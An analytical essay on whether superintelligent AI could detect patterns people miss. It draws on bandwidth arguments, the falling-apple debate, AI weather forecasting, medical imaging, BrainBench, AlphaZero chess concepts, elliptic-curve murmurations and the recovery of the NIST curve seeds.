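Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, thinks that one of these human limits is also a source of human intelligence. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) defines an "embodiment factor", the amount a mind can compute divided by the amount it can communicate. Lawrence puts a desktop computer at about 10 billion operations per second and a billion bits per second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he uses $10^{18}$ operations per second, a rough estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, and about 100 bits per second for speech or reading, which gives a factor of $10^{16}$. If each operation counts as one bit, the computer could report one second of its computation within 10 seconds, while a person would need about 300 million years.

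In his talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, Lawrence compares this with the situation of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke. Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking, at two minutes per word. At about 12 bits of information per word, he communicated 6 bits per minute, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary speaker and billions for a computer. Lawrence (2026) still used these figures in a talk in July.

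Because people can share so little of what they think, each has to keep a detailed internal model of the world and of other people. Lawrence gives the example of a man who comes home to find his partner sitting silently on the sofa. He knows her mother has been seriously ill, so he goes to the kitchen to make her favorite hot drink. Neither of them has spoken, but when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she realizes that he knows what has happened.

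*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) similarly argues that limits on time, computation and communication explain why people learn rapidly, can break problems into parts, and build up culture over generations.

This is a problem for the argument about hidden patterns because people have found many of the deepest patterns by using abstractions. The concept of force let Newton describe a falling apple and the orbiting moon with one law. As Genewein and colleagues summarize Lawrence's view, a machine with high bandwidth may not need such coarse abstractions, so it may never learn to form them, or it may form very different ones.

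The figures behind the embodiment factor are shaky, though the argument requires only a large gap, and the gap is surely large. The estimate for the brain is little more than a guess, and the one for communication leaves out vision, through which people take in far more than 100 bits per second. A better reply is that developers can give a machine a bottleneck if one turns out to be useful, while nobody can widen the human one. Developers already impose a bottleneck to some extent, because a model with far fewer weights than there are bits in its training data can't memorize everything and has to find regularities.

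Current models also learn ready-made abstractions from human writing. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this is enough, and one of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can't get beyond human concepts. The group imagines a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If the barrier exists, today's AI may be superhuman only in speed and memory, although Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might still outperform human organizations.

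Nobody has run that experiment at full scale, so it remains an intuition. Some evidence suggests that machines can learn simple concepts from raw data. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes tests of V-JEPA, a model that learned from ordinary videos by predicting what comes next. When a ball rolled behind an object and didn't reappear, the model's prediction error rose sharply. So it had learned something like the fact that objects still exist when out of sight. But infants learn this too, so it isn't a pattern that humans miss, and it is a big step from there to a concept like force.

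### Three frames of a falling apple

In debates about what intelligence can do, people disagree most sharply over the premise about data. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is set on a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Scientists treat the changes as a string of 0s and 1s. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops.

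The scientists soon notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that the sequence approximately repeats after 16,384 bits, as a picture would if each row resembled the one before. They study the bits for ten years, and one leading theory is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space. They test this theory by showing talented students only the first 32 rows and checking whether the students' models predict the other 224. Then a second picture arrives, in which some of the objects have moved. A third comes a decade later and shows how the motion is changing. By the fifth picture, the scientists' equations predict almost exactly what they see.

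Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using the data from his senses efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that, in theory, one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But thirty well-chosen bits could still pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and a single photo contains millions of bits. Solomonoff induction would get far more out of those bits than any human scientist does.

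titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in April 2023 that the bits in a video are rarely well chosen. A photo taken in a dark room with the lens cap on tells you almost nothing, however many megapixels it has. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal that it is a three-dimensional object, and a few more could reveal that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, each frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones have shown.

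Three frames of a falling apple are enough to calculate its acceleration, if that acceleration is constant. If a camera takes ten pictures per second, the apple might be 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimeters below its starting point in the first three. It fell 4.9 centimeters in the first interval and 14.7 in the second, and the difference of 9.8 centimeters gives an acceleration of 9.8 meters per second squared. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the fourth frame is the first that can test whether the acceleration is constant. If the apple is at 44.1 centimeters in that frame, as predicted, later frames add very little.

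Even a perfect measurement of the acceleration doesn't reveal its cause. titotal points out that the same frames fit many different laws:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything above it.
- Objects have an unseen property, like electric charge, that attracts them to the ground.
- The video is a computer simulation with whatever physics its programmer chose.

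Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a meter apart, the pull between them is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force. General relativity is even harder to detect, because physicists were first convinced by tiny departures from Newton's predictions in Mercury's orbit and in the path of starlight passing the sun.

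titotal also shows the reader a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and asks how anyone could get from them to general relativity. At the end it turns out that both are computer-generated, by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Probability theory explains why more intelligence doesn't help with this. For two laws $A$ and $B$ and some data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

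The left side is how much more likely $A$ is than $B$ after seeing the data. The first fraction on the right is how much more likely it was beforehand, and the second compares how well the two laws predicted the data. If both predict every frame equally well, the second fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A superintelligence's only reason to prefer one law would then be that it was simpler. Simplicity wouldn't favor Newton's law, since it works here only if there is an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times as massive as anything in the picture.

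I think titotal is right about this, but refutes a slightly different claim from the one Yudkowsky made. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely, but acknowledges that he could have meant only that it would think of the equations. A summary quoted in a later LessWrong repost of the story makes a more modest claim, that a huge team of experts could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Under that law, falling objects accelerate steadily, and titotal agrees that an AI could learn this from a few frames.

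The story is fiction, and its message was designed to have a solution. Still, it makes a good case that people leave a lot of information in their data unused. The reply shows that some questions can't be answered from the data, however intelligent the reader is. So whether existing data is enough depends on the pattern. Medical records could show whether two recorded symptoms tend to occur together, but not how a disease depends on a protein that nobody has measured. An ASI could ask for new measurements. Titotal expects that an AI with the same information as human scientists would have found the laws of physics much faster than they did, though it would still have had to do the experiments.

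### Finding a pattern and understanding it

"Humans can't perceive it" could mean that people can't detect a pattern without help, or that they could never understand it even if someone showed it to them. The second claim is much stronger, and most of the evidence is only about the first. Slow reading and a small working memory make patterns hard to find, but whoever finds one can usually summarize it, draw it or explain it in steps. It took Einstein to come up with general relativity, and physics students now learn it from textbooks. In *That Alien Message*, people work out the alien physics, so the story is not evidence for patterns beyond human understanding. The same caution applies to Mucci and Stryker's claim about solutions that humans can't imagine, because people often understand ideas they would never have had themselves.

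Halford's experiment is an exception, because the participants had the graphs in front of them and still couldn't make sense of five-way interactions. But five yes-or-no variables have only 32 combinations, so a machine could print a table with the result for each. Anyone could use the table and check it against new cases, even if they couldn't keep the whole pattern in mind. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on how the word is defined.

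The amount of detail may be a more serious barrier. Lawrence says people struggle to follow computers' decisions because those decisions rest on more data than anyone can absorb. In principle, some patterns are too long for any person to learn. Suppose a text of ten billion random words repeats over and over. A machine that stored one copy could predict every later word. A person could immediately understand that the text repeats, but would need four lifetimes to read it once. Nobody knows how many patterns in nature have an outline people can grasp but too much detail for them to learn, or whether some have no simple outline at all.

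## Predicting faster than humans can

Computers already calculate far faster than people, so speed is the most believable part of the case for superhuman prediction. It is also the only advantage that Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" would have over humans. But a chip's speed is a poor guide to how long a useful prediction will take.

### Neurons and processors

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a comparison from Bostrom's 2014 book. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibers carry signals at up to 120 meters per second, while processors can communicate by light, which travels at 300 million meters per second. Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. If a signal must travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth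 of a second, a brain can be at most about 60 centimeters across, but a computer could be 1,500 kilometers across.

The brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once, so faster components wouldn't necessarily make a machine think ten million times faster. Bostrom points out that anything a person does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in a row.

A language model needs a huge number of processor cycles to produce a single word. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the number for Nvidia chips that are now several years old. A typical language model had about 100 layers, and each needed at least two large multiplications, one after the other. An efficient multiplication took about 100 microseconds, so 200 of them took 20 milliseconds, and the model could write at most 50 tokens per second. At 1.4 billion cycles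 per second, that is 28 million cycles per token.

The post estimates the brain's computing power at about $10^{15}$ operations per second, enough to run the same models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Lawrence's estimate was a thousand times higher, so neither is reliable.

If Anyone Builds It makes a more careful version of the hardware argument. Even if the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person, because transistors switch billions of times per second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to illustrate what physics allows. A chip engineer who commented on the blog post estimated that circuits dedicated to every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need thousands of times more hardware than models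 used at the time.

### Ten bits per second

Another approach is to measure how quickly people handle information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister estimated that human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found similar rates across these different tasks. They counted only information that changes the outcome, such as which key a typist presses, and ignored small variations in how the finger gets there. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries roughly one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

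Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They say that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord help control movement, and that this control uses most of the information a person processes.

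The objection is a good reason not to treat 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain. It matters less here, because people usually study data deliberately. The number also depends on what you measure. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second for sounds and 13 for words.

Language models are much faster than people, especially at reading. If "several books within seconds" means three 90,000-word books in ten seconds, a model reads 27,000 words per second. A person reading at Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute would need 19 hours to read them, so the model is about 7,000 times faster. Models write more slowly than they read because they can process all the words of their input in parallel but usually have to write one token at a time. At the old limit of 50 tokens per second,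 a model writes about 37 words per second, or 450 bits per second at Lawrence's 12 bits per word. That is still 45 times the human figure, and newer hardware is faster.

These ratios are large but far below ten million. They also measure only reading and writing speed. A model that reads a thousand medical records in a minute may still make bad predictions about the patients.

### Weather forecasts

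Weather forecasting is a better test of prediction because each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. For over half a century, weather services have made forecasts by feeding observations into the equations of atmospheric motion and calculating what happens next. This approach has gained roughly one day of useful warning per decade, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

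The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now runs a machine-learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. Its ensemble version, which produces a set of slightly different forecasts to show a range of possible outcomes, learned from several decades of past weather (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). To forecast 15 days ahead, AIFS predicts the weather six hours from now, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, for a total of 60 steps.

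The table compares the two systems with Google's WeatherNext 3, which came out in August 2026. The running times come from ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, Google's *Benefits and limitations* and, for physics-based models in general, Google's *WeatherNext 2*.

| System | Time for one 15-day forecast | Hardware | Spacing of forecast points | Forecasts in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
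| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Hours | Supercomputer | 9 km | About 50 |
| AIFS ENS | Under a minute | One graphics processor | About 30 km | 51 |
| WeatherNext 3 | Minutes | One Google AI chip | 5 to 25 km | 64 |

The difference in hardware is more striking than the difference in time. ECMWF's *Supercomputer facility* lists more than a million processor cores. When AIFS ENS went into service, ECMWF (2025) said the AI model produced forecasts over 10 times faster than the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy. CBS News reports that the US weather agency's AI model takes about 40 minutes to produce a 16-day forecast and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart. These savings exclude training, which takes a lot of computing, although a developer can spread that over many forecasts.

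The AI forecasts are also usually more accurate. Lang and Magnusson found that the first AIFS ENS improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% in the upper air. Near the ground, it predicted temperature better but wind worse. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested Google's model at weather stations that were not in its training data. For temperatures in the first days of a forecast, its error score was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In a six-week trial in summer 2026, Google's model also beat the second version of AIFS ENS by about 10% in the upper air during the first week of the forecasts.

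Rasp and colleagues report that its rain forecasts have errors up to 60% lower than those of earlier global models when compared with a satellite product, but only up to 10% lower when compared with rain gauges. The gauges are the fairer test because the model was trained on the satellite product.

Results for extreme weather are more mixed. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models mostly do better on extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tend to predict the intensity of events better. They also concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, which are outside the range of the AI models' training data.

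Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, came to the opposite conclusion about heat. They argue that earlier studies mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast and learn by minimizing the squared error. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, a forecast of 35 has an average squared error of 25, while a forecast of 40 has one of 50. Such a model therefore learns to forecast 35, even if it has the odds of a record exactly right.

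Wessel and colleagues therefore compared AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, using data for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to a similar level, but the AI models still had better scores overall. This is strong evidence that a model can predict heat beyond anything in its records. However, it covers only one year and doesn't settle whether a model can do the same for storms or rain.

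AI weather models are compared with other computer programs, because no human forecasts the weather of the whole globe by hand. Computers were already far better than people at this when all the programs were physics-based.

The newer programs still depend on the older ones. AIFS takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based system. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tested a major update of that system, errors in the first AIFS version's temperature forecasts grew by up to 20%. The developers had to train the new version on data from the updated system to fix this.

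### Three gains from speed

A faster program can give the same answer sooner, give more answers at once, or give an answer in time to act on it. It can achieve some of these gains without the others.

Speeding up a calculation helps less when most of the delay comes from something else. Rasp and colleagues assume that a WeatherNext 3 forecast becomes available seven hours after the time it starts from. About six of those hours are spent waiting for input data, and at most one is spent running the model and distributing the results. Running the model instantly would therefore cut the delay by no more than a seventh.

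The bigger gain may be the number of scenarios a model can produce at once. Google's cyclone model produced 50 at a time in 2025 and produces 1,000 in 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly becoming much stronger, and the model gets that chance right, a set of 50 independent scenarios will contain no such case about 60% of the time. With 1,000 independent scenarios, this would happen only about once in 23,000 sets. But if the model wrongly treats the sudden change as impossible, producing more scenarios won't reveal it.

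With a delay of about seven hours, a forecast for six hours after the starting time arrives too late to be useful, and Rasp and colleagues note that nobody uses such forecasts in practice.

More accurate forecasts can also give people more time to prepare. Google DeepMind found that its cyclone model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people an extra day of warning. That day comes from better predictions rather than faster computing, which would save only a few hours. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa.

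### When thinking is not the slow part

The same problem affects research. Suppose that a share $w$ of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If a machine thinks $s$ times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $s = 1000$, the factor is about 9.9. A ten-year project that includes one year of waiting would take one year and three days. Even infinitely fast thinking would only bring it down to one year.

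| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |

Under the definition by Genewein and colleagues, an ASI must do the work of a whole research field in a tenth of the time or less. If human experts would spend more than a tenth of their time on experiments that nobody can shorten, faster thinking alone would not be enough to meet that standard.

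A more intelligent system could also spend less time waiting for experiments, by simulating some and choosing the others better. If there were 1,000 possible explanations, only one of them right, and each experiment took a week, testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten weeks would be enough. Even halving the waiting time in the ten-year project would raise the speed-up from 9.9 to about 19.6.

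WeatherNext 3 is a modest real example. Its developers added satellite images that are available within about an hour, so the model can make a new forecast every hour instead of every six. Rasp and colleagues found that this gave two to three extra hours of warning for rain, more than making the model run instantly would have given.

The reply is right that waiting time isn't fixed, but it applies to some fields more than others. A simulation is reliable only if its makers already know the relevant rules well enough, and those rules are often what the experiment was meant to find out. An experiment that rules out half of the explanations may not exist, or may need an instrument that takes years to build. Some processes are also slow. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years unless they find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the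 result. Finding that sign is a search for a hidden pattern, and researchers would need some patients' ten-year results to check that the sign is reliable.

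## What existing systems have found that people had missed

AI systems have already found patterns that people had missed in eye photographs, chess, number theory and old codes. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but their findings are evidence about why people miss such patterns and whether people can understand them once a machine has found them.

### Medical images

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published a neural network that could tell from these photographs whether a patient was male or female. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, which means that it would give a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network also estimated patients' ages with an average error of about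 three years.

If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means that the network is right about 91% of the time. The March 2026 paper *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* incorrectly describes this AUC as meaning that the network is right 97% of the time.

A neural network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ophthalmologists can't do better than chance at this, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). The comparison is a bit unfair to them, because the network learned from almost 1.8 million labelled photographs, while ophthalmologists have no reason to practise, since the patient's sex is on the chart.

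Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated Poplin's result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reached an AUC of 0.93. But they used photographs from UK Biobank, a British health database that had also supplied some of Poplin's. On photographs from elsewhere, their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. So the pattern is real, but a network's accuracy depends on whose eyes were photographed and probably on the camera.

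Networks that learned from more photographs have mostly done better, as these figures collected by Delavari and colleagues show.

| Study | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, earlier study of healthy eyes | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Delavari and colleagues, diabetic eyes | 2,071 | 0.75 |

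We would expect this if the pattern is spread over many weak cues that each take many examples to learn. The studies also used different patients, so comparing them can't test this conclusively. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of clinic patients and reached only 0.80.

People do know some of the cues. The 2023 paper *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that measured the color of the retina, the course of its blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Women's discs were more oval on average, for example. Together these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults.

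A rough calculation suggests how much is still missing. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the gap between the average man's score and the average woman's, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The gap is about 1.09 for the known measurements and 2.66 for Poplin's network. When sets of cues are independent, the squares of their gaps add up, and $2.66^2$ is about six times $1.09^2$. The network therefore seems to use the equivalent of six independent sets of cues, each as informative as the set that people can name. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so the six could easily be four or eight.

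Delavari and colleagues looked for the missing cues in people with diabetic eye disease. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, so that the network couldn't use those differences. The network identified sex correctly about 69% of the time on 448 photographs it hadn't seen. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, highlighted the center of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. Earlier maps of healthy eyes had highlighted similar areas in both sexes. Heat maps show where the evidence is, but not whether the network is using a vessel's width, its color or something else, and the March 2026 paper calls the features behind the prediction elusive.

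A more troubling finding is that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Reading Race*. In the journal version, published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as lead author, the AUC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Body-mass index and visible disease didn't explain the result, since they predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61. The networks kept working when the researchers cropped the images or added noise. The evidence that people can't do this is mainly the general experience of radiologists, who know of no way to read race from an X-ray.

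A 2025 study of heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, got closer to identifying the cues. A network could predict with very high accuracy whether a patient was Black or White from a single magnetic resonance image. It remained accurate after the researchers removed the heart from the image, but did worse when they cropped the image tightly around the heart. Heat maps highlighted the fat under the skin and image artefacts, which are flaws that the scanning process introduces. The artefacts are a reason for caution, because a network can rely on how an image was made as well as on the patient's body. X-rays may contain different cues.

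### The results of experiments

BrainBench tests whether a language model can predict what neuroscientists will find. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each question shows two versions of the abstract of a recent *Journal of Neuroscience* article, and the test-taker has to pick the original. The altered version keeps the background and method but changes the result, so a drug that improved memory in the original might impair it in the altered version.

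The language models pick by measuring how much each version surprises them. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that the model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, which is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

for a text of $n$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token after reading the earlier ones. In the paper's illustration, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version one of 2.173. This means that the model gave a typical token a probability of about 69% in the original and 46% in the altered version. The size of the gap serves as the model's confidence.

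The models averaged about 81%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63%, and those with the most expertise in the relevant subfield scored 66%. Luo and colleagues also trained one model further on neuroscience papers, which raised its score to 86%. Both people and models were right more often when they were confident. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so today's would probably do better.

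The neuroscientists answered alone, and most definitions of ASI would require a machine to do more than outperform individuals. Suppose eleven neuroscientists voted on each question, each was right 63% of the time, and their errors were independent. The majority would be right about 82% of the time, roughly matching the average model's 81%. Real experts share many of their errors because they read the same papers, so they would need a larger panel to match the model, or might never match it. Even so, much of the gap between 63% and 81% may come from comparing the models with individuals instead of groups.

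The models had most likely learned a huge number of small regularities that the experts had not, such as which methods tend to go with which effects, spread over more papers than anyone could read. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* supports this explanation, because it found that models trained on scientific text with the word order reversed also did very well on BrainBench. Reversing the text preserves statistical links between a method and a result, though a person who could only read backward would probably struggle to build up a theory of how the brain works.

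BrainBench also tests whether a model can predict the results that journals published, which is slightly different from predicting nature. Journals prefer some kinds of result to others, so a model that had learned editors' preferences would score well without knowing any more about brains.

### Chess concepts

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. It must therefore contain chess knowledge that people lack, but this knowledge is in the form of millions of numerical weights. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to get some of it out and teach it to people. The journal PNAS published the work in 2025. The method has five steps:

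1. They collected positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. In these positions, the stronger version probably knew something that the weaker one didn't.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered. The network represents any position as a long list of numbers, $z$. They looked for a direction $v$ in which the preferred line scored higher at every step $t$, so that $v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$, while using as few of the numbers as possible. Each such direction is a candidate concept.
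3. They found positions that scored highly for a concept and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the stronger one's choices there. If the student didn't then improve on other positions with the same concept, they threw the concept out.
4. They compared the remaining concepts with the network's internal activity on games by strong human players and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better, since people may already know the others.
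5. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and finally tried a fresh set.

All four grandmasters did better after studying the solutions. The lesson consisted of positions and moves, with no explanation in words, so the players had to work out each idea themselves. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

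The evidence for this is fairly weak. If the lesson had no effect and both sets of positions were equally hard, all four players would still improve by luck up to one time in 16. Practice may also explain some of the gain, because the players had got used to these strange puzzles by the last round.

The more serious problem is the third step. Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, so they selected for concepts that are easy to teach. The study shows that some of AlphaZero's extra knowledge is within human reach, but not how much. AlphaZero's other concepts may be ones that no grandmaster could learn.

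The rules of chess are public, so in principle people could have found these patterns by working through enough variations, but that takes too much calculation. Grandmasters also avoid some calculation by following principles, which usually work but sometimes lead them away from the best move. In some positions, they probably hadn't considered it.

### Murmurations

An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - x + 1$. Mathematicians study these curves partly by counting solutions in clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again at 0 on reaching a prime $p$. The expected number of solutions is about $p$, and $a_p$ is $p$ minus the actual number. With $p = 5$, this equation has seven solutions, so $a_5 = 5 - 7 = -2$. Another important property of a curve is its rank, which is 0 if the curve has finitely many solutions in ordinary fractions and higher if it has infinitely many.

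Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had found that fairly simple machine-learning programs could guess a curve's rank from its values of $a_p$ surprisingly well. In 2022, Alexey Pozdnyakov, a student working with them, tried to see what the programs were using. He averaged $a_p$ over thousands of curves with the same rank and plotted the average for each prime in order. The averages rose and fell in waves, which the group called murmurations because they were reminded of a flock of starlings.

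The wave is visible only in an average over many curves. For a prime near 1,000, $a_p$ typically varies from curve to curve by about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, so a wave that shifted the average by one unit would be undetectable in one curve or even a hundred. Over 10,000 curves the standard error is about 0.3, and the same shift would be about three standard errors.

The human baseline is better here than in most of the other cases, because number theorists had compiled tables of elliptic curves for decades and many experts had studied them closely. The averaging can be done in a spreadsheet, but nobody had thought to do it. The machine's results showed that the numbers contained more information about rank than anyone had expected, and a person then found the wave by drawing a graph. The discoverers call it "a case study in AI-assisted mathematics" in the title of a 2026 paper, which *Universal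 murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026) cites.

Mathematicians have since found similar waves in many related objects. *Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) notes that Nina Zubrilina has proved that they exist for a large class of modular forms, which are functions closely related to elliptic curves. The original pattern is easy to see on a graph but was harder to explain. As of April 2025, according to Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), there were "no theorems, conjectures, or even heuristic predictions" for it. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) attributes the difference to formulas that let mathematicians calculate the averages exactly for modular forms and their relatives. Cowan derived a version for elliptic curves, but he sorted the curves differently and had to assume other unproved conjectures.

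### The seeds of the NIST curves

Elliptic curves also protect a large share of internet traffic. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of them for encryption and digital signatures. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that they have the form $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$, in clock arithmetic with an enormous prime. Nearly every value of $b$ seems safe, but someone might have chosen one that secretly makes the code weak. To rule this out, the designers derived each $b$ by scrambling a 20-byte "seed". However, the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which never explained how it chose them, so people began to suspect the seeds instead.

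The only lead came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had produced them. He thought he had scrambled a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the original wording.

Three years later, a team at the AI company Anthropic found the source of the seeds with the help of the company's model Claude, as *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports. The seeds came from drand48, a standard random-number generator, and not from a joke. drand48 always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, which in this case was the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd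 block of 20 bytes that the generator produces when its starting number is a particular second on August 16, 1997.

Valsorda's list contains ten published seeds, which take 1,600 bits to write out. A short program can reproduce all ten from six starting times and ten counts, which take about 310 bits. That reduction is too large to be a coincidence, so this is a very clear example of a real pattern.

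The calculation was also small enough for anyone to do. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the seed of another curve, P-192, turns up on the 139th try. A computer that generated a billion random numbers per second could check every possible starting time for that seed in about three minutes. People had missed the answer because Solinas's honest but mistaken memory led them to pursue the wrong idea.

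Cook is not very impressed by this part. He writes that the search took a lot of brute force, and that coming up with ideas to test was itself "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction". He may well be right, but a system that tests plausible ideas much faster than people do will find what people missed because they stopped at the first good explanation.

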